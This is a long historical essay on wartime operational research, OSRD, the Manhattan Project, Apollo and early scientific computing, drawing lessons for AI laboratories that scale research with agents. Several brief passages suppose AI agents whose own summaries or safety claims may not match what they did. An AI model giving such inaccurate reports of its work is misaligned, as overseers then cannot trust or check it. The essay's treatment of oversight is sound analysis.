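The argument also assumed that a U-boat would slip past the escorts and attack ships individually. The Admiralty's analysts realized that large convoys would be much less safe if U-boats fired salvos into the mass of ships from a distance. A computer simulation by Lloyd and colleagues supports their concern, although the Germans never adopted the tactic.

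### Why commanders acted

Nobody had asked Blackett about convoy size. He later observed that in most of the important cases the analysts had found the vital problems themselves, and McCue thinks this was also true of the depth-charge problem.

To find such problems, the analysts needed records that did not depend on what crews believed had happened. In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had photographs from two months of night bombing examined. They showed that only about a quarter of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. An AI laboratory could miss similar problems if its staff read only the agents' own summaries of their work.

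The analysts also needed access to senior commanders. The head of a section usually held a rank equivalent to wing commander, below the heads of the staff branches, but could go directly to the commander in chief. H. Larnder, who led Coastal Command's section from the end of 1942, compared its position to that of a court jester, who could say things that nobody else could.

Larnder used this privilege carefully. In guidance from 1943, he told the section's scientists to work with officers during an investigation and while drafting the report. When a report went to a senior commander, the branches concerned would attach their comments, and Larnder wanted them to have little to add except their agreement. Reports for readers outside the command needed a covering letter from the air staff. If the letter did not support the findings, Larnder thought the section had failed, because it had not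 convinced its own colleagues. Members also gave advice in conversation and in notes on files, so officers did not have to wait for a report.

Embedding means placing researchers inside the organization that will use their findings. The clearest evidence that it helped comes from Fighter Command, whose research section moved a short distance from headquarters in 1943. According to the Air Ministry's history, the section's work soon fell below standard once it was separated from the operations and intelligence staff. Attendance at meetings mattered too. The scientists had no representative at the meeting where Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the depth charge, and the history calls that decision almost certainly a mistake.

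### Rank, ministries and Bomber Command

The history describes relations between scientists and officers as good on the whole, but there was friction. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that scientists set out to prove their preconceived ideas, whether right or wrong. Senior officers at Transport Command feared that their section was overreaching, though technical officers greatly valued its reports. Scientists who did not know basic military etiquette could also provoke hostility.

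The Air Ministry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production disagreed over who should control the scientists. The Ministry of Aircraft Production had recruited them, and its director of scientific research argued that his ministry should appoint and control every scientist working for the Air Ministry. The air staff replied that many operational problems were outside that ministry's expertise, and they wanted each section to keep reporting to its commander. The dispute lasted until the summer of 1945, when the ministries agreed that one adviser would deal with the use of equipment and another with its development and production.

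Because the commanders kept control, nobody effectively coordinated the sections. The official history suggests that more unified direction would have helped with work such as planned maintenance, which was useful to the whole air force.

Access to the commander did not guarantee frank advice. Bomber Command's section had 48 scientific officers by 1944, and its head, Basil Dickins, could see the commander in chief, Arthur Harris, at any time. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked there, told Web of Stories that Dickins was useless because he never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear.

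This is one man's recollection, and the section did report unwelcome facts. For example, it found that on 61% of 178 sampled flights in 1941, the navigator never established the aircraft's position. Harris praised the section's work highly. But he could have welcomed advice on how to bomb more accurately without wanting to hear that the bombers might be more useful elsewhere.

Coastal Command's scientists argued for more long-range aircraft to hunt U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay, though others thought this would divert effort from bombing Germany. John Slessor, who then led Coastal Command, strengthened the patrols but would not take aircraft from convoy protection or the bombing campaign. He later wrote that the scientists should "stick to their lasts", and that nobody could forecast the result of a battle by doing sums.

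From May to early August 1943 the patrols sank 28 U-boats, which supported the scientists' case. Then the U-boats stopped surfacing by day, and over the next three months 162 crossed the bay and only three were lost. McCue considers the scientists' predictions more right than wrong. But following their advice would also have given their own command more aircraft. Embedding researchers in an organization helps it use their research, but may make them less impartial when it competes with another organization for resources.

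### The American groups

Blackett's paper inspired the US Navy to set up its own antisubmarine research group in 1942. Each RAF section belonged to one command, but the American group worked on a single problem for both the navy and the Army Air Forces. The air forces cooperated with it at least as well as the navy did. According to HistoryNet, civilian analysts persuaded American naval leaders to attack German tankers, despite the risk of revealing that the Allies were reading Enigma messages.

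When the group's leader, the physicist Philip Morse, was shown a room full of reports on U-boat attacks, he asked for time to think before reading them. His team spent a week working out a mathematical theory of submarine search. McCue contrasts this with the British, who started from data and added a theory later, if at all.

In 1942 Williams developed a theory of search for the Bay of Biscay. In this theory, the expected number of sightings equals the area searched times the density of surfaced U-boats. If crews search an area that should contain 20 surfaced boats and see 10, they are missing half, perhaps because the boats dive first.

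The American Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from Britain, sent two lawyers and four scientists to train with Bomber Command's section in October 1942. John Harlan, later a Supreme Court justice, led the group. The Americans thought a lawyer used to working with experts could master a new problem quickly and prepare a case, which is useful when presenting findings to a busy general.

### Have the scientists had too much credit?

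Wartime scientists probably got their findings used, in at least some cases, by working with military officers. The Air Ministry's history relies mainly on accounts that the operational research sections wrote themselves, but its preface says many results came from teamwork with officers. The historian William Thomas argues that the scientists studied and adapted existing military methods rather than replacing them.

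The camouflage of patrol aircraft fits that view. Timothy Walton credits Coastal Command's section with recommending white paint, which made aircraft harder for U-boat lookouts to see. But by the spring of 1941, before the section formally existed, one of the command's groups had asked to replace the black paint under its aircraft with light blue. The scientists encouraged these experiments. They also made mistakes, such as promoting a low-level bombsight that failed and doubting the one that eventually worked. Even then, crews sank more U-boats by judging the release by eye than with a bombsight.

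Some of the best-known ideas had been proposed earlier. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defense by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918, but nobody acted on it. Williams's report on depth charges cited a December 1939 paper that had already emphasized the importance of U-boats on or near the surface. Williams had nearly two years of attack records to support the point, and worked in the same headquarters as the officers who could press for new depth-charge settings. Both probably helped, and heavy shipping losses must also have made those officers more willing to listen.

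## How did wartime research and Apollo grow so fast?

Coastal Command's research section could stay tiny because it mostly looked for better ways to use weapons the RAF already had. Developing new technology took far more people. The United States had to find them quickly in 1940, as it prepared for war, and again in 1961, when President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing an American on the moon. Both times, the government paid existing universities and companies to do most of the work.

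### Buying research by contract

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create a committee for military research. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), the committee started with eight members and decided at its first meeting to contract research out instead of doing it itself. This was a radical choice because the government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

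That summer the committee surveyed universities to find out what equipment and researchers they had. It favored institutions that would need the fewest new people and buildings, even though this concentrated the money. Nearly half of OSRD's funding went to MIT, Harvard and Caltech, and OSRD's leaders included people from all three.

The contracts specified a problem and a date for the final report but left the methods to the researchers. Each contract ran for a short period, such as six months, and OSRD usually extended it if the work was going well. Officials could review a project within a week, and contractors almost always started work before signing a final contract. Some companies refused the original patent terms, which let the government decide who would own any inventions. After long negotiations, OSRD offered companies the first right to patent their inventions in return for a free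 license for military use.

By October 1941, war research had involved 78% of the top American physicists and 52% of the top chemists. Spending by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) rose from $6.2 million in the 1940–41 fiscal year to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after that. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million. Tens of thousands of scientists worked on OSRD's projects, but its own staff never exceeded about 1,500.

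Contracting partly avoided the limit on growth that Penrose described, because each contractor already had managers who knew its staff and equipment. An AI laboratory that starts thousands of agents does not also gain managers who know them. Gross and Sampat caution that much of the evidence about OSRD comes from people who helped run it and had their own views on science policy to promote.

### Radar at MIT

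OSRD's largest program developed radar. In the fall of 1940, a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device for generating microwaves that became the basis of the American program. MIT's Radiation Laboratory began work that November with about 20 scientists and grew roughly two-hundredfold in less than five years, to nearly 4,000 staff. Bletchley Park grew about 45-fold during the war.

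The Radiation Laboratory was testing radar sets on MIT's roofs by January 1941. As it grew, OSRD's research committee rejected a proposal to divide its work among several universities, because it thought a split would reduce efficiency and cause problems with security and coordination. But the committee did move the work on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people. That work was easier to separate because it had different aims and stricter secrecy.

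The scientists first expected to hand manufacturers a working model and let them copy it. But few companies had made radar before, and hundreds of subcontractors needed training, specifications and test equipment. Companies began sending engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device, and later its researchers followed their designs through production. Military testers also misused some new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from their tests, so OSRD sent scientists into the field with the equipment, much as British commands had brought in operational researchers.

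By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, over five times what OSRD spent on all its research. An institution that budgets only for research may therefore badly underestimate the cost of using the results.

### When more research did not help

OSRD's work on penicillin shows that extra research did not always produce results in time. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to make penicillin by chemical synthesis. Some scientists promised results within months, but the effort did not succeed during the war. Other companies grew penicillin from mold, and raised monthly output from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. The prospect of synthesis allegedly made companies slower to build plants for growing mold. Laboratories could make a similar mistake if they put off building systems for checking research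 because they expect better AI to make those systems obsolete.

In the malaria program, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best known product of this work, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. American troops instead took atabrine, a drug sold before the war, after further studies in 1943 found it safe and effective. During the war, settling doubts about atabrine helped more than testing thousands of new compounds.

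### From fission research to factories

OSRD also ran the early research on an atomic bomb, spending about $19 million on more than 100 contracts. By May 1942 scientists had five methods of producing the material for a bomb but could not tell which would work on a large scale, so the program's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five. In December a group in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, but its reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Most of the remaining work was engineering and construction.

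In May 1943, OSRD transferred its contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves. Groves turned the research groups into an engineering and production effort and brought in industrial companies to run the production sites. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) lists the project's yearly spending, taken from an official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

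| Year | Manhattan Project spending |
|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | $16 million |
| 1943 | $345 million |
| 1944 | $939 million |
| 1945 | $610 million |
| 1946 | $281 million |

The Manhattan Project had almost no staff in late 1942 and 125,310 in June 1944, but very few of them did research. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the Army built and ran plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the center of the scientific work, accounted for 4% of the spending and had at most a couple of thousand people.

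Even the total of 125,310 leaves out most of the hiring. About 20% of Hanford's construction workers left every month, so a site with 10,000 workers would have had to hire 2,000 a month to stay the same size. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb before the end of the war, although some may have been hired more than once. This turnover is a poor precedent for AI, because software agents do not quit. The division of spending is more relevant, because AI agents that design an experiment or a factory still need somebody to build it.

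### What the wartime research left behind

OSRD closed after the war, but its effects seem to have lasted for decades. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting patents to American patent data from 1930 to 1970. They defined a cluster as one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD funding, then compared how patenting changed over time in clusters with larger and smaller shares.

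Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in clusters with higher and lower OSRD shares. Afterward, if one cluster had twice the OSRD share of another, its patenting relative to prewar levels was about 20% higher than the other's by 1960 and about 30% higher by 1970. Communications patenting in Middlesex County rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

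Gross and Sampat tested simple explanations for why the effect lasted. Little of it came from patents that built directly on OSRD inventions or from patents by firms that had taken part. The effect was also about the same size whether a place received more or less government research money after the war. They conclude that the wartime work attracted other firms and inventors, who then attracted more. In 1980, employment in the electrical industries was roughly 90% higher in counties where OSRD had funded related research than in counties where it had not. However, Gross and Sampat had no comparable employment figures from before the war, so some of that gap may be older.

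The growth was also uneven. It occurred entirely in the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, while patenting declined in clusters with little OSRD funding. Some of the gains may therefore have come from researchers and firms moving, so comparing places cannot show how much the country gained overall. Gross and Sampat's comparison with other countries gives some evidence of a national gain. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded most had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the same technologies. In medicine, according to NBER's *Crisis Innovation*, OSRD's work prepared the way for a surge of new drugs after the war, although medical research received less than 5% of its budget.

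The uneven growth fits the theory of absorptive capacity. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden increase in research labor may widen the strongest laboratories' lead over the others.

### Ten contractors for every NASA employee

NASA grew from about 10,000 employees in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. Its contractor workforce grew much more, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. At the peak, NASA had more than ten contractor employees for each of its own, compared with fewer than four in 1960. Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator at the time, explains in a memoir published by the agency that it planned to get most of the additional labor from industry, universities and other parts of the government.

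The table, from Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982), shows how much NASA spent on contracts and other purchases. It covers the whole agency, but Apollo took about two thirds of NASA's funding in 1966.

| Fiscal year | Spending (millions) | Share going to companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $337 | 52% |
| 1961 | $756 | 56% |
| 1962 | $1,551 | 66% |
| 1963 | $3,231 | 70% |
| 1964 | $4,594 | 77% |
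| 1965 | $5,187 | 79% |
| 1966 | $5,032 | 81% |
| 1967 | $4,651 | 83% |
| 1968 | $4,133 | 83% |

In June 1961 a NASA study group divided a moon landing into 1,200 tasks and estimated the time, workers and money for each. It concluded that acquiring land and building facilities would take longest. NASA had little experience of construction and no time to develop it, so Seamans and NASA's head, James Webb, asked the Army Corps of Engineers to do the work. The study group thought a landing was possible in 1967 and would cost $12 billion. The landing happened in 1969, and the whole program cost $19.4 billion.

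### Keeping enough engineers to judge the work

Because contractors did so much of the work, NASA needed people who could judge its quality. In the 1950s the Air Force had lacked enough engineers of its own to direct its missile programs, so it hired a company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct them. But NASA had inherited several groups with the necessary skills, including the laboratories of an older aeronautics agency and Wernher von Braun's rocket team. Their engineers wrote the specifications, evaluated bids and gave contractors technical direction. NASA's leaders worried that without this in-house knowledge the agency would become captive to its contractors.

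They had good reason to worry, because in 1961 most of NASA's research contracts paid all acceptable costs plus a fixed fee, which gave contractors little reason to economize. Changing suppliers could also be expensive. When NASA wanted ten improved Delta rockets, it calculated that a new manufacturer would cost an extra $10 million to $20 million and delay launches by 18 to 30 months. Levine adds that without the existing manufacturer's experience, NASA would have found it hard even to write the specifications.

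The work of managing contracts grew faster than the staff. According to *The Program Management Concept*, purchasing transactions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965, roughly doubling the number per employee. Engineers at the launch site had to hand their work on the rockets to contractors and supervise them instead. *Moonport*, a history of the site, describes this change as difficult for many of the engineers because they preferred working on the hardware.

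Researchers who switch to supervising AI agents may feel the same way, and the laboratory would benefit somewhat from their preference. Cohen and Levinthal argue that people keep the ability to judge research partly by doing it. For a similar reason, the Army made some equipment in-house at Huntsville, where von Braun's team worked before joining NASA, to keep its engineers close to research and development. An AI laboratory could likewise reserve some projects for people, even if agents would finish them sooner.

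### A record of every change

Systems engineering means making the parts of a complicated machine work together. The Saturn rockets alone had more than 250 subcontractors, who supplied millions of parts, and a change to one part could force changes to others. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who became Apollo's program director, brought in a practice called configuration control from the Minuteman missile program. Staff kept a record of the exact current design, and nobody was supposed to change the design until the people responsible for the affected parts had approved.

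On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA's review board found faults in the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control.

The board also found that nobody knew how many tasks were unfinished when the manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft. At delivery, 113 significant engineering orders (instructions to change something) had not been carried out. Engineers issued another 623 after delivery, and 22 of these had not reached the configuration records by the time of the fire. NASA knew about some of the company's problems, because Phillips had strongly criticized its management after a review in late 1965.

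This is good evidence that oversight had fallen behind the work, but weaker evidence that rapid growth caused the fire, because NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier and much smaller Mercury and Gemini programs. Several successful flights had probably made the danger easier to overlook.

Afterward George Low, the new manager of the Apollo spacecraft program, led a board that reviewed proposed changes. It met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. It considered about 19 changes per meeting, which a group of senior people could manage. AI agents could propose that many changes to a shared codebase in minutes, so a laboratory would have to decide which ones still needed a person's approval.

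### After the peak

NASA's purchases fell by a fifth between 1965 and 1968, before the first moon landing, because contractors had finished much of the development. Contractor employment dropped by more than half between 1965 and 1970. NASA's own staff shrank more slowly, to about 25,000 by the mid-1970s. After the Second World War, many scientists also left OSRD's large laboratories, and other agencies took over many of its contracts. The Manhattan Project declined too, as Congress debated its future.

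The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) found that funding rose and then fell rapidly for the bomb, the moon landing and the energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. A laboratory can shut down AI agents more easily than an agency can dismiss thousands of engineers. But the laboratory may be left with reviewers and data centers it no longer needs, and it could lose track of what the agents learned if nobody is responsible for keeping it.

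### What was ready beforehand

Both expansions redirected people who already had most of the necessary training. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the bomb project could use many European scientists who had moved to the United States in the 1930s and a strong new generation of American physicists. Apollo could draw on companies that had spent years building missiles.

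Much of the science and engineering was also already under way. Physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began, and they knew the basic science of radar before the war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. NASA was already negotiating for the large F-1 rocket engine in 1959. Its engineers test-fired the first stage of the Saturn I rocket in May 1961, the month Kennedy announced his goal, and launched it that October.

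The goals were concrete enough to help people choose between projects. Bush's first condition was that a project help win the war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he thought would matter only in later wars. He also had direct access to Roosevelt and could approve urgent requests immediately. Groves could claim scarce materials ahead of other users. At NASA, Webb and two deputies made the final choice of major contractors.

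An AI laboratory could have several of these advantages, since agents can supply much of the trained labor and a company's leaders can set its priorities. It is harder to set a goal that people can divide into tasks. NASA did this with the moon landing, and a laboratory can do it for a project such as reducing deception on a benchmark, but nobody has yet produced a comparable list of tasks for making sure that a much more capable system is safe.

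### A Manhattan Project for AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that such a program could allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the end of 2027, around two years ahead of the existing trend. They assumed that the government would combine private companies' computing resources and spend about as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks, which would be between $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

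Berg and Ho were not recommending such a project, and they assumed that it would have plenty of money and political support. They also noted that the experiments needed before a very large training run take time, and that extra computing power might not speed them up. They estimated the supply of computing power, not whether anyone could check and use the research that the resulting models produced.

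In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, make the public distrust AI and encourage a dangerous race with China. They want an open, civilian program that would spread AI through the economy, fund safety research and support uses such as education and health care.

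Their objections to secrecy are persuasive, but Apollo is an odd precedent for such a broad program. The Congressional Research Service groups it with the Manhattan Project because each had a single clear goal and the government as its customer. A program with many aims and users is more like OSRD. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, argue that OSRD is a better model for some current problems, such as the many separate research questions that Covid-19 raised. But most of OSRD's users were in the armed forces, and it could work more closely with them than any agency could with every school and hospital.

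Other scholars think these famous examples are misleading. In 2010, the economist David Mowery and colleagues rejected the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for climate change research, partly because private companies and people around the world would have to adopt the results. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, points out that the Manhattan Project's secrecy hid its rising cost from Congress but failed to keep Soviet spies out. Bush had told Roosevelt in 1942 that the bomb would cost about $400 million, but it cost around $2 billion. Wellerstein finds Apollo much less troubling but notes that many Americans at the time considered it extravagant propaganda.

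Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that AI lacked the Manhattan Project's money, settled science and well-defined problem. The objection about money is weaker now, since Berg and Ho projected that American spending on AI hardware alone would average about $230 billion a year. A lack of theory has also been less of an obstacle to building capable AI than Martin and Halina expected. They suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison, because many companies built it piece by piece and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

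The point about defining the problem still applies to alignment. Everyone at the first atomic test in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked. If thousands of AI agents reported that they had made a new model safe, the people in charge would have no test nearly as decisive. The scientists who built the bomb also had little say in how it was used. A group of them in Chicago failed to persuade the government not to use it as a weapon.

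## How did electronic computers change laboratories?

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did their calculations with desk calculators and punched-card machines. Electronic computers soon did the same arithmetic thousands of times faster. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the path of one artillery shell. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and first ran in late 1945, needed about 30 seconds. Summerscales (2023) reports that ENIAC was more than 1,000 times faster than its closest electromechanical competitor.

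In some fields, scientists then spent years finding faster ways to write programs, prepare data and make sense of the output.

### Following neutrons at Los Alamos

The power of a nuclear explosion depends on how quickly free neutrons multiply. A neutron may escape from the bomb, bounce off an atom, be absorbed by one, or split one and release more neutrons. Physicists could estimate the chance of each event, but they could not solve equations covering all the possible sequences of events. In 1946 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann worked out an alternative, the Monte Carlo method. With this method, physicists follow a sample of imaginary neutrons, use random numbers to determine what happens to each one, and count the results.

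Suppose that 40% of neutrons split an atom, that each split releases 2.5 new neutrons on average, and that all other neutrons are lost. The number of neutrons stays level, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. If 44% split an atom, the number would grow by 10% each generation. Estimating this percentage from a sample of 100 neutrons gives a typical error of about 5 percentage points, too large to tell 40% from 44%. A sample of 10,000 reduces the error to half a point. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes a hundred times as much calculation, so the method became practical only when calculation became fast.

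*Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, traces how the first of these programs developed. In March 1947 von Neumann sent Los Alamos a plan with 81 steps. Operators then programmed ENIAC by rewiring cables and setting switches, and the plan would have used 80% to 90% of the machine's programming capacity. Von Neumann and his collaborators decided to convert ENIAC first, so that it could follow a longer list of instructions stored as numbers. The program first ran in April and May 1948, on seven test problems, and ENIAC worked productively for about half of the scheduled time. Calculations for actual weapons followed that autumn, about 20 months after the plan.

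Handling punched cards was the slowest part of the job, taking thousands of times longer than electronic operations. Each card described one neutron. During the first run, operators sorted the cards after every pass and copied or removed some by hand to keep the sample at 100. The programmers had already reduced the number of cards by making ENIAC generate its own random numbers and follow a neutron through several events before punching a new card. For the second run, they let the sample grow, which eliminated the sorting. The second run produced about 100,000 cards in three weeks, compared with just over 20,000 in ten days for the first, though some of the extra cards recorded events that the first program had not logged.

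In February 1949 Ulam reported an error in one of the weapons problems, and the team had to run the problem again. The head of Los Alamos's theoretical division complained that ENIAC was still experimental as a tool for serious work. The laboratory kept using ENIAC because its own best machines were punched-card machines until 1952.

### A language that physicists and programmers shared

The historian of science Peter Galison calls early computer simulation a "trading zone", where people from different fields could work together without agreeing about everything. He compares their way of communicating to a pidgin, a simplified language that traders develop when they have none in common, and which can later grow into a full language, or creole. A physicist might take a random number to represent chance in nature, a mathematician could treat it as part of a method for solving an equation, and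 an engineer had to make the machine produce it, but all three could discuss the same program. The scientists called their simulations "experiments", and these were especially valuable for the hydrogen bomb because nobody could study controlled fusion in a laboratory at the time.

Haigh and colleagues think this account is broadly right but overlooks one of the main participants, John's wife, Klara von Neumann. She had no mathematical training beyond school. She took primary responsibility for turning the plan into diagrams and code, ran the program at the Army's laboratory with the physicist Nicholas Metropolis, and wrote the report explaining how it worked. She was something like a gatekeeper in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, though she translated between physicists and a machine rather than between groups of people.

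The shared language also changed with use. John von Neumann had published strict rules for drawing a program as a flow diagram, with different kinds of boxes for mathematics and for storage. By December 1947 the team had dropped the parts they found cumbersome, and the whole program fitted on one sheet of paper.

### Keeping pace with the weather

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a weather forecast by hand during the First World War. The calculation took weeks, and the forecast was badly wrong. He later imagined a hall of 64,000 human computers calculating fast enough to keep up with the world's weather.

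In the spring of 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney tried again with ENIAC. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer and used one equation, which University College Dublin (2016) gives as:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ (zeta) is the air's spin relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation, which increases toward the North Pole. Their sum stays the same as the air moves, so air traveling north loses some of its spin relative to the ground. ENIAC applied this rule at 270 points about 700 kilometers apart in three-hour steps, so a one-day forecast took eight.

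Each one-day forecast took about a day to compute, so Charney's group was "just able to keep pace with the weather", as it wrote in a passage quoted on the website History of Information. Much of that time was spent reading, printing and sorting punched cards. The group expected a computer then under construction in Princeton to compute a forecast in about half an hour, even with more closely spaced points.

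Routine forecasting also needed an organization that could meet a deadline every day. The Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up a joint unit in July 1954. According to NOAA's *Our History*, it first issued forecasts made by hand, then installed an IBM 701 computer in March 1955. Regular computer forecasts started that May. Before the computer could start, people had to collect observations from hundreds of weather stations, remove the errors and estimate values for each point on the grid. The unit gradually automated this work too.

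The first routine computer forecasts were no better than those of experienced forecasters. They became regularly useful only in about 1958, after the unit had changed its models and its handling of data. Forecasts of extreme weather took even longer to improve. Jones (2004), in *50th Anniversary of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction*, notes that in the early 1970s forecasts of snowstorms and hurricane-force winds were still useful only about 12 hours ahead.

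### A quarter of a million spots

At Cambridge, the biochemist John Kendrew wanted to find the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. X-rays passing through a protein crystal make a pattern of spots on film. Each spot corresponds to a wave, and adding all the waves gives a map of where the molecule's electrons are. The darkness of a spot gives the height of its wave, but adding the waves correctly also requires their phases, or how far each wave is shifted, which the film does not record.

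Kendrew and the programmer John Bennett described using EDSAC, Cambridge's first electronic computer, for this kind of sum in 1951. The first three-dimensional model of myoglobin came six years later. For part of that time the main obstacle was finding the phases, which faster arithmetic could not supply. Kendrew's colleague Max Perutz then showed that crystallographers could work them out by attaching heavy atoms to the protein and comparing the patterns. In *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, Kendrew (1962) recalls testing several hundred compounds before finding two or three that attached in the right way.

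After that, computing power became a limit. The number of spots needed rises with the cube of the detail, so a map three times as sharp needs about 27 times as many. In 1955 no computer was fast enough to use all 25,000 of myoglobin's spots, and Kendrew planned the work in stages.

| Stage | Spots used | Smallest detail | What the map could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 400 | 6 Å | Chains |
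| 1959 | nearly 10,000 | 2 Å | Groups of atoms |
| Unfinished in 1962 | about 25,000 | 1.4 Å | Individual atoms, just barely |

(An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimeter.)

The final sum for the 1959 map took about 12 hours on EDSAC II, a much faster machine. But the team first had to measure about 250,000 spots, because it needed films of several versions of the crystal at different exposures. Kendrew did not want to repeat this, and for the last stage two colleagues supplied an instrument that measured the X-rays directly and recorded them on punched tape for the computer. By then Kendrew thought the field's greatest need was a reliable way to attach heavy atoms, which was a problem in chemistry.

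Other crystallographers took several years to start using electronic computers. By the 1960s they were enthusiastic, and *The Roots of Bioinformatics* reports that they had written dozens of programs for many parts of their work.

### A production line for photographs

Particle physicists at Berkeley had the opposite of Kendrew's early problem, because they expected far more data than they could analyze. Their bubble chambers were tanks of liquid hydrogen held just above its boiling point. Charged particles left tracks of bubbles in the hydrogen, which a camera photographed. In April 1955, when the largest working hydrogen chamber was four inches across, the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed one 72 inches long. His proposal also called for semiautomatic measuring machines and computer programs to reconstruct the tracks.

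The chamber first operated in March 1959 and could produce about a million photographs a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. Scanners looked through the film for interesting events, and operators measured the tracks on machines called Franckensteins, after their designer, Jack Franck. One computer program then reconstructed the tracks in three dimensions, and another tested which combination of particles could have made them while conserving energy and momentum. Physicists had previously done that test by hand, adjusting the angles and momenta until they fitted, and an experienced person could finish only a few a day.

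While several of the group's physicists were writing the testing program, a respected visitor saw the pile of unanalyzed results and objected. The visitor argued that they would have some important physics within a month or two if they did the work by hand. Alvarez thought they would learn more over the next few years by finishing the program. By 1968 the group was measuring more than a million events a year with only modestly more staff. Managers of an AI laboratory may face similar pressure to put their best people on immediate results when better checking tools would be worth more later.

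Some tools arrived late. The group began work on a faster measuring machine, the Spiral Reader, in 1956. The first version failed, and the second was inflexible and kept breaking down. The third, controlled by a small computer, began working about a decade after the first attempt.

Computers also made it easier to find patterns that were not real. A computer could print hundreds of graphs from one experiment, and a bump in one of them might be a new particle or chance. If each of 100 graphs has a 1% chance of a convincing false bump, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Alvarez suggested a program that would generate 100 fake graphs from a smooth curve, so that physicists could try to pick out the real one. The first time they tried this, a physicist who had been confident of a discovery looked through the pile without knowing that it included the real graph, picked two of the fakes as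 significant, and dismissed the rest, including the real one. A laboratory could test human or AI reviewers the same way, by mixing in results it knows are meaningless.

The group may have become less likely to notice unexpected events when its physicists stopped looking at all the film themselves. In 1956, before there were professional scanners, the physicists noticed some tracks of an odd length, often with a small gap in the middle. They had ignored the gaps at first because nobody had seen them before. The tracks came from muons, short-lived relatives of the electron, that were causing hydrogen nuclei to fuse. Scanners trained to record known kinds of events could easily have missed these tracks.

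### Programming and waiting

All these projects needed programmers, and programming was slow. John Backus, who led IBM's development of the programming language FORTRAN, later recalled that in the early 1950s writing and correcting programs could account for three quarters of the cost of running a computer.

One response was to reuse code. A subroutine is a piece of code that does a common job, such as finding a square root, whenever another part of the program needs it. Haigh and colleagues believe that the 1948 Monte Carlo program was the first program ever run that stored a subroutine once and called it from several places. Cambridge had built a library of 87 subroutines for EDSAC by 1951, so each new user had less code to write.

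FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let scientists write something close to ordinary algebra and have the computer translate it into machine instructions. John Backus's team, which developed the language, described a programmer who, after a one-day course, wrote a program in four hours using 47 FORTRAN statements. The computer turned these into about 1,000 instructions, which the programmer estimated might have taken three days to write by hand, plus the time to find mistakes. This was IBM's own example, but the language spread quickly, and many scientists learned to write programs themselves.

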